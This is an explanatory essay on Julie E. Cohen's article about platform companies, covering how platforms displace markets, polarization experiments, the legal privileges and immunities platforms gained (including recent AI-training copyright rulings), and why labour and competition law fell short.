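# Julie E. Cohen's "Law for the Platform Economy" and the governance of platforms

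## What Cohen means by a platform, and why she says platforms replace markets

*Law for the Platform Economy* (2017) is an article by Julie E. Cohen, a professor of law and technology at Georgetown University, about companies such as Google, Amazon, Facebook and Uber and law's role in their rise. Cohen wrote it for *Future-Proofing Law* (2017), a UC Davis Law Review symposium on how law would adapt to new technology. She adapted it from a book in progress that became *Between Truth and Power* (2019). She starts from the premise that the platform is the core organizational form of an economy based on information. She writes that platforms "do not enter or expand markets; they replace (and rematerialize) them".

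### Polanyi's transformation and Cohen's

The premise rests on an analogy with *The Great Transformation* (1944), in which the Hungarian political economist Karl Polanyi described how industrial capitalism took shape in England. Land, labour and money became commodities, although nobody had produced them for sale. Over the same period, exchange moved from local communities, where custom governed it, to the market, where price did. Polanyi thought reformers and the state had built the market. The harm it did provoked what he called a countermovement, in which societies tried to bring the market back under control with protective laws, from labour laws to tariffs.

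Cohen describes three parallel shifts under informational capitalism, an economy in which profit comes chiefly from controlling and processing information. Intangible resources become property. Labour, land and money become data, as when a driver's working day becomes a record of positions, journeys and ratings that a company can analyse. Exchange moves again, from the market to platforms.

Cohen does not see these changes as automatic. In *Introduction: Information Platforms and the Law* (2018), she describes information technologies as highly configurable, so parties with money and an interest can shape them. She says the same parties fight in legal institutions over what counts as normal business. In 2017 she saw some human costs beginning to appear, but thought it too early to say whether Polanyi's last stage, a countermovement, would follow.

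An analogy like this can guide an inquiry, but it does not establish that a third great shift in exchange has taken place. Cohen's case for that shift depends on her account of what a platform is and how it works.

### Markets, networks, infrastructures and platforms

A market, in the idealized sense that law and economics inherited from the industrial era, is a meeting place of buyers and sellers that nobody runs, where supply and demand settle quantities and prices. A platform is also a meeting place, but a company with its own aims owns it and mediates every interaction there through software and contract terms. Cohen calls this intermediation. Her examples of platforms include online marketplaces, operating systems for computers and phones, social networks, labour exchanges, payment systems and trading systems.

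Cohen also distinguishes platforms from networks and infrastructures, which writers on the information economy often confuse with them. A network is a pattern of connections through hubs and nodes, and its members usually gain as others join, which economists call a network externality. An infrastructure is a shared resource, such as a road or power grid, that people use to produce other things. Infrastructures can have very different owners. For example, banks run the interbank transfer system as a club, while many local electricity suppliers operate as utilities.

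Platforms use networks and supply infrastructure, but Cohen defines them by their use of friction. A platform company has to attract people, because its service gets its value from the number of people using it. It also has to obstruct the kinds of connection that would let them leave together for a rival. For example, a merchant who has collected thousands of favourable reviews on one marketplace generally cannot carry them to the next. Users are free to leave in theory but mostly stay, a result Cohen describes as "sticky".

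### What is old in the platform and what is new

Cohen acknowledges that platforms had precursors, including the Sears, Roebuck catalogue. Around 1900 it grew from a mail-order watch and jewellery business into a national shop selling goods as varied as pianos and farm equipment. It gave manufacturers access to customers across the United States, but Sears knew little about those customers as individuals and stocked what it imagined they would want. Manufacturers could also do without the catalogue, and many did, some because Sears demanded such large quantities and others because they feared local shopkeepers would boycott them.

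The other ancestor is the Nielsen ratings. Arthur Nielsen, a market researcher, began with a device that recorded when a household's radio was on and which station it was tuned to. His company later moved into television and combined the recordings with demographic information and paper diaries kept by sample households. Nielsen sold advertisers knowledge of the audience. Cohen says such knowledge provides "legibility", meaning that it makes people measurable and predictable to those who want to sell to them or manage them. The ratings also shaped what they measured, because advertisers and broadcasters acted on the ratings as though they were the audience.

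Platforms combine access and legibility, and change how both work. Access used to be an advantage that a manufacturer could decline. For many sellers, it is now almost a requirement for reaching any customers, and it comes with legal and technical terms they cannot negotiate.

The change in legibility began with the web cookie, which researchers at the browser company Netscape developed in the mid-1990s. A cookie is a small piece of code that a website places in a visitor's browser so that the site can recognize the browser again. Without cookies, an online shop would lose the contents of a shopping cart between pages. But a cookie that persists after the visit also identifies visitors when they return, and advertising or payment companies with a presence on the site can place their own cookies. Nielsen had to recruit households and extrapolate from a sample, whereas cookies let anyone who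 ran a server collect data on each visitor as a by-product of the visit.

Phones, wearable devices and household sensors later extended this collection beyond the browser. Cohen calls this process datafication, which means turning everyday activity into structured data that companies can collect and analyse continuously. She argues that companies first exploited whatever data the technology happened to produce, then designed new technology to produce more.

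The business succeeded, and by the figures Cohen cites, Google and Facebook together took about 65 per cent of digital advertising revenue in 2017. The five largest platform firms had a combined market value of just under $3 trillion. Cohen puts it above $3.5 trillion because her footnote counts Google's parent company, Alphabet, twice, once under each of its stock tickers.

### Three strategies of dominance

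Large networks tend to grow larger without help, because newcomers join the hubs that already have the most connections. Cohen identifies three strategies platform companies use to turn that tendency into lasting dominance.

One is to charge different groups different prices. A platform company deals separately with buyers, sellers and advertisers, and can serve one group below cost if another makes up the difference. An invented example shows why this is profitable. Suppose a booking site connects diners with 50 restaurants. Running the site costs $1,000 a month, plus $1 for each diner. Each restaurant will pay 10 cents a month for every diner it can reach, so each diner brings in $5 in restaurant fees. The site attracts 400 diners if it charges them $2 a month, and 1,000 if it charges them nothing. A new rival, also free to diners, has attracted 100.

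| Invented example, per month | Diners | Fees from diners | Fees from restaurants | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site charges diners $2 | 400 | $800 | $2,000 | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| Site is free to diners | 1,000 | $0 | $5,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| New rival, free to diners | 100 | $0 | $500 | $1,100 | –$600 |

The site more than doubles its profit by giving away a service that costs it money. The rival cannot undercut a price of zero, and it has too few diners to charge restaurants enough to cover its costs. Diners see only a free service, which is one reason antitrust law has trouble with such firms.

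Another strategy is paid placement. Sellers join a platform to be found, but joining alone does not make them visible among thousands of others. Google sells sponsored search results, and in 2017 Amazon had a programme for "featured" merchants. Cohen worries that buyers of such placement cannot easily check what they have bought, and that other users cannot easily tell whether the company is favouring someone, or itself, without disclosing it.

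The last consists of agreements between large and small platforms. A payment processor, music service or game maker signs up with a dominant platform to gain access to its users, and the dominant platform learns more about what those users do. The dominant platform runs the risk that its partner may grow into a dominant intermediary itself, as browsers and search engines once did. The smaller partner may find the platform bringing out a competing product, and it has no good way to monitor how the platform treats the two products.

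### How far platforms replace markets

If a market is a place where supply and demand set prices, Amazon has not replaced it. Independent merchants set most of the prices on the site, and they cut them when a competitor does. But Amazon controls nearly everything else about a sale, including who may sell, what fees sellers pay, which offer a shopper sees first, and what buyers and sellers learn about each other. A merchant with the lowest price can still lose the sale if its offer appears on the third page of results.

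Uber fits Cohen's claim better. Riders and drivers do not negotiate the fare. The company's software calculates it, raises it when cars are scarce, and offers the trip to a driver, who can accept or decline. Supply and demand still affect the fare, but through a formula that the company owns. Even so, Uber seldom displaced a free market. In many cities, public authorities had fixed taxi fares and limited the number of licences, so Uber took over much of their rule-making role.

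Vili Lehdonvirta, a social scientist at Oxford, reached a position close to Cohen's from such cases. Lehdonvirta (2016) argues in *Institutional characteristics of the "platform economy"* that platforms may be a distinct institutional form, neither markets nor the hierarchies of ordinary firms. They compete with the state to make exchange between strangers possible, for example by using ratings in place of enforceable contracts. He acknowledges the benefits of platforms more readily than Cohen does. Platforms can be more open to newcomers than a licensed trade, and he doubts that Uber threatens drivers more than it threatens the profits of taxi-licence owners. But he expects two-sided network effects to push platforms towards lock-in and monopoly.

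Many economists would reply that there is no need to speak of platforms replacing markets, because a platform is a firm serving a two-sided market. Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole, whose 2006 paper Cohen cites, call a market two-sided when an intermediary can change the volume of trade by charging one side more and the other less by the same amount. Newspapers did this with readers and advertisers long before the internet, and payment card companies do it with shoppers and shops. On this view, Uber is one more firm competing with others for riders and drivers, and the market is where they compete.

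Cohen does not dispute the theory, from which she takes her first strategy, but she objects to what it leaves out. A theory of prices explains why diners in the example pay nothing. It explains less about a company that also writes the rules of the exchange, ranks the participants and keeps the records. How much that matters depends largely on whether people can leave. A driver who keeps two apps open still faces a market, made up of platforms, and so does a merchant with a busy website of her own. A merchant who can find customers in only one place has to trade on the platform's terms.

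Cohen's contrast is weakened by comparing real companies with a market that she herself describes as idealized and fictional. Actual markets have often had owners and rules, as any stock exchange does. Her claim is more persuasive as one about who governs exchange, and at what scale, than as one about the disappearance of prices and competition.

### Whether platform design polarizes people

Cohen extends her argument from trade to politics. She grants that platforms make it easier for people to find one another and act together, citing Occupy Wall Street, Black Lives Matter and the Arab Spring. But she argues that the same design intensifies polarization. Platforms make it easy for like-minded people to form groups, and such groups tend to harden in their views. Algorithms then steer controversial material towards the people most receptive to it, and reward headlines that provoke an emotional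 response.

Cohen says in a footnote that the term "filter bubble" may mislead people into thinking that internet users never see opposing views. In her account, the bubble consists of the convictions users already hold when they read those views, and the algorithm caters to those convictions.

The studies she cites on this point mostly describe what users read and how they feel. Researchers have since altered people's feeds and measured the effects, usually on affective polarization, or hostility towards the other party's supporters. They commonly measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards a party from 0 to 100 degrees. They also report effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary.

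The largest early experiments were run on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election by academics and the platforms' owner, Meta. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, found that the median American user received about half of all content from politically like-minded sources and 15 per cent from sources on the other side. In a sample of 23,377 users, they demoted like-minded sources in the feeds of a treatment group for three months. Such content fell to 36 per cent of what the treated users saw, against 54 per cent in the control group. The researchers detected no change in any of eight measures of political attitude, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

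Andrew Guess and colleagues, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), replaced users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. Users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content, but their polarization did not change. A third experiment in the project removed reshared posts and also had no effect on attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

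These results are strong evidence against the simple echo-chamber theory, but weaker evidence against Cohen's version, in which the harm comes from how material plays on existing hostility. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues came closer to testing her version in an experiment on X, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). They used a language model to find posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users during the 2024 campaign. The experiment lasted ten days, with the first three as a baseline. According to the paper's first version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), users who saw fewer such posts ended 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and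 users who saw more ended 2.5 degrees colder. The margins of error were wide, running from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming effect.

So hostile posts do make people somewhat more hostile. The evidence is weaker that X's own algorithm shows people more of these posts than they would otherwise see. Piccardi and colleagues thought this likely, since political posts drew more engagement than other posts and the algorithm favours engagement. But hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones.

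In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching it off for people who had been using the algorithmic feed had no effect, probably because the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off.

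That asymmetry is a reason for caution about the Meta experiments, which could only remove an algorithm from people who had used it for years. But it does not support the claim about polarization, because Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarization in either direction. They did find a shift in opinion, which is different from the effect Cohen describes and arguably more troubling.

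The broadest test so far covers Facebook, X and Reddit together. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to apply five alternative rankings to the feeds of 9,386 users, with a control group, over six months around the 2024 election. Some rankings promoted posts that appeal across party lines, and one added news from reliable sources. Together, the rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other by 1.5 degrees. Support for partisan violence did not change. This effect is far smaller than Nyhan and colleagues could have detected, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

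All these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people, while politicians, publishers and everyone else kept writing for the usual algorithm. Cohen's claim is about the whole environment, including how ranking affects what people choose to write. Stray and colleagues expect that changing the algorithm for all users would have a larger effect, partly because people would change what they write, but their experiment could not measure this. On present evidence, the ranking of posts has a small effect on partisan hostility, and Cohen's broader claim remains untested.

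Their usage data also bear on Cohen's argument that commercial pressure drives platform design. The alternative rankings cut time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, as one would expect if those companies had already tuned their feeds to hold attention. On X, however, time rose by 0.32 minutes, so a less divisive feed there need not have reduced the time users spent.

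## The four legal advantages that platforms gained

Contracts, fees and ranking rules would give a platform company much less control if courts did not back them. Cohen argues that American law has backed them, mostly as the unplanned, cumulative result of lawyers and lobbyists pursuing their clients' interests one dispute at a time.

Cohen sorts these results using a scheme that the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld published in 1913. In this scheme, an entitlement is any legal advantage one party holds against another. Hohfeld distinguished four kinds, each of which puts the other party in a different position.

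| Entitlement | What the owner of a garden has | Where that leaves others |
|---|---|---|
| Right | She can require strangers to stay out | Strangers have a duty to stay out |
| Privilege | She may cut down her own tree | A neighbour who liked the shade has no right to stop her |
| Power | She can sell the garden | Strangers now owe their duty to the buyer |
| Immunity | Nobody else can sell her garden | A neighbour who tries to sell it changes nothing |

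Most of what platforms gained was legal advantages other than new property rights, such as privileges to take things and immunities against lawsuits. A company can profit as much from these as from ownership.

### Rights: control of data without ownership

Platform companies control the data they collect almost as firmly as an owner would, although intellectual property lawyers commonly say that nobody can own data, and US copyright does not cover facts. Cohen calls this "performative enclosure". A company acts as though the data were its property, and its contracts and software make everyone else act that way too.

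The process begins with the access-for-data bargain, the standard contract under which users give a platform their data in exchange for access. Like sellers, users cannot negotiate the terms, and most do not read them. The company keeps the data and its algorithms secret, which lets it invoke trade secret law against anyone who obtains them improperly. Its software also limits outsiders' access to the data. An advertiser can pay Facebook to reach people likely to want a pram, but never receives a list of them. App developers get selected data through interfaces that Facebook designs.

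A contract normally binds only the people who agree to it, which makes it a poor substitute for property. This matters little when everyone who wants the data has to sign, but more when anyone can read the pages without an account. Bright Data, an Israeli company, collects such pages automatically and sells the results. Meta and X both sued it, and judges in California ruled against both in 2024. In Meta's case, the judge found that the terms of Facebook and Instagram did not cover the collection of public data by someone who was logged out. In X's case, the judge held that X could not use contract and state law to build a private copyright system for posts its users had written. Platforms can therefore enclose data much more effectively behind a login than on public pages.

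The same contracts usually contain an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court and bars users from bringing class actions. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), which Cohen cites, a couple objected to paying about $30 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. The Supreme Court enforced the arbitration clause in their contract. Few people will pursue $30 on their own, so a ban on class actions can mean that no one brings a claim.

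Lawyers have since turned some of these arbitration clauses against the companies by filing thousands of individual claims at once, since the company must pay a fee for each one. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after receiving more than 75,000 such claims. The tactic requires a law firm willing to recruit thousands of claimants, so it helps with a few large grievances but not with ordinary ones.

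### Privileges: personal data as raw material

Before a company can enclose data, it has to collect that data without anyone having a right to object. US law makes this possible largely by omission. Most American privacy statutes cover a single sector, and most allow collection with consent, which companies presume from their users. In Cohen's account, the remaining personal data becomes a kind of public domain, available to whoever gathers it first. She calls the reasoning behind this "productive appropriation" because companies justify taking the data by what they later make from it.

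Cohen thinks calling such data "raw" is misleading, because platform companies cultivate it, much as industrial farms grow maize varieties that suit the mill.

Her main legal analogy is *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990). Doctors at UCLA treated John Moore for leukaemia and removed his spleen. They developed a valuable cell line from its cells and patented it. Moore sued, claiming that they had taken his property. The California Supreme Court held that he had no property in the diseased tissue once it had left his body, though he could sue over the doctors' failure to obtain his informed consent. Cohen points out that the ruling kept only Moore out of the market for human tissue, though law students often learn the case as one that keeps the tissue itself out. The court contrasted his claim with that of the scientists who had worked on the cells, and worried that claims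 like his would hold back research.

The parallel is closest on consent. Moore could still sue over how the doctors had obtained his agreement, but he had no claim to the proceeds. American privacy law leaves most users in a similar position, except that they have usually clicked "agree". The parallel is weaker on ownership, because a spleen comes from one person, while the record of a purchase or a message involves at least two parties, and it is not obvious which should own it.

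The privilege also affects who can sue. A plaintiff in a US federal court needs standing, which requires a concrete injury, and defendants argue that collecting data injures nobody. Cohen cites a 1995 Illinois case in which American Express rented out lists of cardholders sorted by spending habits. The court reasoned that a single name had little value, and that the company created the lists' value by sorting and combining names. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must show concrete harm even where Congress has given them a right to sue.

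The Court has since gone further in the direction Cohen described. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Court let only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other businesses seek damages for the false alerts.

Cohen argues that lawsuits change little even when they end in payment, and gives two examples. Facebook's Beacon service told users' friends about things they had done on other websites, and Google's Buzz used people's Gmail contacts to fill in their public profiles. Facebook settled for $9.5 million and Google for $8.5 million, which were small sums relative to the number of people affected and the profits at stake. According to Cohen, the companies promised clearer explanations and better consent procedures, but did not agree to stop.

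Cohen is too critical of the Beacon settlement, under which Facebook closed the service. But Chief Justice John Roberts noted in 2013 that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from starting the same programme under a new name.

A later case fits her argument less well. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to obtain written consent before they collect biometric data such as face scans, and people can claim at least $1,000 for a violation without proving loss. Illinois users sued Facebook over its photo-tagging feature, and the company settled for $650 million. In November 2021, Facebook shut down its face recognition system and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and unclear regulation, so the lawsuit does not fully explain the decision. Even so, the Illinois legislature had turned companies' privilege to collect this data without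 consent into people's right to refuse, and Facebook changed its behaviour.

### A test from AI training

AI companies have been sued for copying books, articles and code without asking to train their models. They justified the copying by what they made from the material, much as data companies do. But authors and publishers already hold copyrights, so AI companies need an exception, and they rely on fair use. Fair use permits some copying without permission, depending on factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. In Hohfeld's terms, the author has a right, and fair use is a privilege that overrides it.

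In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, in a settlement the court approved in July 2026 (Mills, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, 2026). Also in June 2025, another judge ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Both rulings depended on the evidence in the particular case (EconoTimes, *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*).

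Ross Intelligence, a legal research startup, fared worse after training its search tool on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to court decisions in its Westlaw database. A trial court ruled against Ross in February 2025, and the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed on September 29, 2026. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the Third Circuit's ruling as the first US appellate decision on AI training. The court held that copyright protected 2,243 of the headnotes and that Ross could not claim fair use when it had trained a system to compete with Westlaw.

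The decision's reach is disputed. Mills takes it to rule out fair use wherever a licensing market for the material exists or is emerging. That is probably too broad, because, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case. A court in New York may be among the next to address the question. The suits against OpenAI there had reached summary judgment by October 2026. That month the Copyright Alliance (2026), which lobbies for copyright owners, filed a brief arguing that AI training is not a transformative use and that a market for licences already exists.

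So far, these cases support Cohen's view that the legal category matters. Authors can make an AI company justify its copying in court, while people whose posts and searches go into similar systems usually cannot. But the right to exclude others explains only part of the difference. Anthropic's legal exposure came from piracy, since the judge had found the training itself lawful. US copyright law also allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, without proof of loss. The Illinois privacy law has a similar provision, which suggests that fixed damages give plaintiffs much of their power in both fields.

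### Immunities: speech, Section 230 and the laboratory

Cohen calls the third advantage "expressive immunity". It comes partly from the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. For most of American history, courts treated rules about commercial communication as regulation of commerce and left them alone. The Supreme Court began to protect advertising in the 1970s, though less strongly than political speech.

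In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions to target their marketing. The majority objected that the law singled out particular content and particular speakers. Cohen worries that almost any privacy law has to define which information and which companies it covers, so opponents can attack nearly all of them on the same ground. Courts have not always accepted the argument. In 2021, an Illinois judge refused to dismiss a suit against the face recognition company Clearview AI under the state's biometric law, although the company had claimed First Amendment protection.

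Courts reject most suits against platforms under Section 230 before reaching any constitutional question. This 1996 statute shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Under older law, a bookshop could be liable for a defamatory book if it knew what the book contained. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL even though it was slow to remove defamatory messages after a complaint.

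Cohen argues that Congress pictured the internet as a neutral conduit for what people wanted to say. Platform companies now select and rank what people see, which is hard to describe as neutral. Courts nevertheless accepted that ranking is a form of speech and that it does not make a company the publisher of its users' posts.

Section 230 immunity is wide but has never been complete. Cohen's article cites a 2010 study by the legal scholar David Ardia, which found that roughly a third of litigated cases survived a Section 230 defence. That figure leaves out people whose lawyers advised them not to sue.

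Cohen also describes a newer argument, in which companies present their platforms as "information laboratories". In 2014, a Facebook data scientist and two academics published an experiment on almost 700,000 users. They had changed the emotional tone of the posts in users' news feeds, then used software to look for changes in what the users wrote. Critics objected that Facebook had not told its users. Defenders replied that marketing always involves experiments. Cohen thinks this reply makes manipulation seem routine and leaves the company's own experts to deal with the problems that manipulation causes. Companies can use the laboratory idea to argue that they should be left alone, but unlike Section 230, it gives them no defence in court.

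The Supreme Court strengthened the companies' free speech claims in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how large platforms could moderate posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority wrote that a company engages in protected expression when it applies its own standards to a feed such as Facebook's. The majority did not decide whether the same is true when an algorithm responds only to users' behaviour.

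That victory created a problem for platforms, because a company that claims its feed as its own speech has more trouble arguing that it merely passes on the speech of others. Two months later, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, the Third Circuit relied on *Moody* to hold that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations to a ten-year-old girl, who had died after attempting a "blackout challenge" she saw there. Cohen had found courts accepting both positions in 2017, but the Third Circuit treated the first as a reason to reject the second.

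Other plaintiffs avoid Section 230 by suing over a service's design instead of its content. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman by designing their services to be addictive, and in June 2026 a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies appealed in July, ABC News reported in *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The $6 million award is trivial for either company, but many similar claims are pending. Much will depend on whether appeals courts think a feed's design can be separated from the posts in it.

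Chatbot companies have a weaker claim to Section 230 protection, because their own systems produce the words. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let the product liability claims proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no appellate ruling.

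### Powers: blocking without a court

Governments and copyright owners have long wanted online companies to block material on their behalf. US copyright law already lets an owner send a takedown notice to a site that hosts an infringing video. A site that ignores the notice risks losing its protection from liability. The owner therefore has a power in Hohfeld's sense, because sending the notice changes the site's legal position without asking a judge. Cohen calls this kind of blocking "fiat interdiction".

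The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), proposed in 2011, would have extended such powers by creating procedures to block whole websites and cut them off from payment companies. Observers widely expected it to pass, but Congress shelved it after Wikipedia and many other sites went dark in protest in January 2012.

A good deal of blocking followed anyway. Payment companies agreed with copyright trade associations to restrict sites accused of infringement. Google began demoting sites that attracted many takedown notices, and by 2017 every major company that hosted users' material automatically filtered uploads for infringement. Cohen argues that such compromises give platform companies day-to-day authority over what people can post and make the companies' decisions harder to contest. The companies published figures on the takedown notices they received, but gave no comparable account of their own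 filtering.

Voluntary filtering does not fit Hohfeld's category well. A company that removes a video from its own servers is mostly using a privilege, because the uploader has no right to have it hosted there. Cohen's practical point still holds, since a person without that right has little to argue in court. Legislation can give users ways to challenge private blocking. Since 2024, the EU's Digital Services Act has required platforms that remove a post to give the user reasons, and all but the smallest must also offer an appeal.

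### Kapczynski on the role of law

In *The Law of Informational Capitalism* (2020), a Yale Law Journal review of Cohen's later book, Yale law professor Amy Kapczynski finds Cohen's account of law more convincing than Shoshana Zuboff's. Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) portrays Google as thriving on lawlessness. Kapczynski replies that a rule allowing the first comer to take data is as much a legal rule as one that gives the data an owner.

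She thinks Cohen passes over some of the legal changes that made enclosure possible. Courts began to enforce contracts that people accept with a click. The definition of a trade secret also expanded, from a formula or device in continuous use in a business to almost any valuable information that a company keeps secret.

Kapczynski's larger criticism is that Cohen explains how law creates private power but says less about how law protects that power from voters. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so a government may owe compensation for disclosing them. A federal appeals court later relied on that decision to strike down a Massachusetts law requiring tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients. She expects companies such as Google to make the same argument against any law that opens their data or algorithms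 to the public or to competitors. If they succeed, Cohen's description of data as property only in practice will no longer be accurate, at least for data that qualifies as a trade secret.

Kapczynski also places some responsibility on the campaigners and academics who fought for an open internet, including herself. Many of them opposed property rights in data and wanted courts to treat software as speech. These positions turned out to suit Google very well and helped platform lawyers and lobbyists, whose goals were quite different. Cohen had helped lead a group of law professors who argued in a brief that a ban on software for breaking copy protection violated the First Amendment.

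## Why labour, competition, consumer and communications law fell short

In the last part of her article, on courts and regulators, Cohen explains why existing law failed to restrain platform companies. Her reasons vary by field. Platform companies could stay outside the definitions on which labour law depends. Competition and consumer law did cover them, but with methods designed for other kinds of business. In communications, no single regulator had authority over all the companies that decide how information travels. Cohen proposes no remedy, and her conclusion leaves open how the law should best change.

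### Labour law and the word "employee"

Laws on work and transport protect people through what Cohen calls "definitional gateways". The US Fair Labor Standards Act guarantees employees a minimum wage and overtime pay, so a company without employees owes neither. Uber and TaskRabbit, an app for hiring people to do odd jobs, said they were information businesses that put workers in touch with customers. Their contracts were written as licences to use the company's software, though critics found terms in them that are usually found in employment contracts. This is a simple case of regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging a business so that it falls outside a rule or between two regulators.

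Uber drivers sued in California to be recognized as employees. The federal judge doubted that Uber was only a software company, but the case never reached trial. In 2018, an appeals court enforced the arbitration clauses in most drivers' contracts, and in 2019 Uber settled with the rest for $20 million without reclassifying them as employees. California then passed a law that presumed most workers to be employees. Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent about $200 million on a ballot measure, Proposition 22, to exempt themselves, and voters approved it in 2020. The measure treats app drivers as contractors and guarantees them 120 per cent of the minimum wage for time on a job, but not for time spent waiting for one.

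The federal test for whether a worker is an employee or a contractor has changed with each administration. In November 2026, the US Department of Labor replaced a Biden-era rule with one that returns to the first Trump administration's approach. The new rule takes effect on 22 January 2027 and gives most weight to the company's control over the worker and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss (Gayed, 2026, *The DOL Just Flipped Its Contractor Test Back*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, expects the rule to let employers hire contractors "with confidence". The rule does not settle the status of Uber drivers, who choose their own hours but not their fares. States can also apply stricter tests.

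Some states have stopped contesting whether ride-hailing drivers are employees or contractors. Massachusetts reached a settlement with Uber and Lyft in 2024 that set minimum pay for drivers without making them employees. Massachusetts voters also gave drivers a way to unionize as contractors that year, and the California legislature did the same in 2025.

The European Union has tried to make it harder for platforms to avoid treating workers as employees. Its 2024 Platform Work Directive creates a presumption of employment, which shifts the burden of proof onto the platform company (European Labour Authority, 2025). Under Article 4, how people actually work should be the main guide to their employment status (EUR-Lex).

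Two features weaken the directive's presumption of employment. Every draft contained a single version for the whole EU, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Implementing the Presumption of Employment of the Platform Work Directive*, but under the final text each country must write its own, based on its own concept of employment. The presumption also applies only where the facts indicate direction and control, so a worker still needs some evidence of how the app manages her.

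The directive's rules on management by algorithm avoid the problem of employment status because they also protect people who are genuinely self-employed. Companies must tell workers how automated systems judge them, and only a human can decide to suspend or dismiss a worker. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. European regulators could already act against some of these practices. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

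EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that unions warn other countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws.

Germany had not even published a draft, and it has a further problem because subcontractors employ many of the riders who deliver food for platforms there. These riders may have an employment contract, but with a small firm that does not control the app. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, has suggested requiring platforms to employ riders directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support the idea in *Employees without Employers*.

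### Competition law and the price of zero

Competition authorities often look for market power by examining prices. A company that can raise its price well above cost without losing customers probably has few serious rivals. But a platform company may charge one group of users nothing, so Cohen considers price an unreliable sign of its power. She adds that regulators' usual distinction between horizontal dealings (among rivals) and vertical ones (between suppliers and customers) fits platforms badly. A merchant on Amazon is Amazon's customer and, if Amazon sells the same goods, its rival.

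Cohen thought such markets had proved too complex for courts used to simpler models. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court adopted the economics of two-sided markets, which made some platform companies harder to sue. American Express barred shops from steering customers towards cards with lower fees. The trial court found that the company had raised its fees to shops 20 times in five years without losing much business. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this was not enough, because the plaintiffs had to show harm to shops and cardholders taken together, and cardholders received rewards. The ruling covers platforms on which two groups take part in a single transaction, so it may not protect services funded by advertising.

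European regulators had already found a theory of harm that did not depend on price. In June 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for giving its own shopping comparison service a prominent place in search results while demoting rivals. Cohen cites the fine as evidence that Europe was making more progress than the United States. That progress was slow, since the EU's highest court did not uphold the decision until September 2024.

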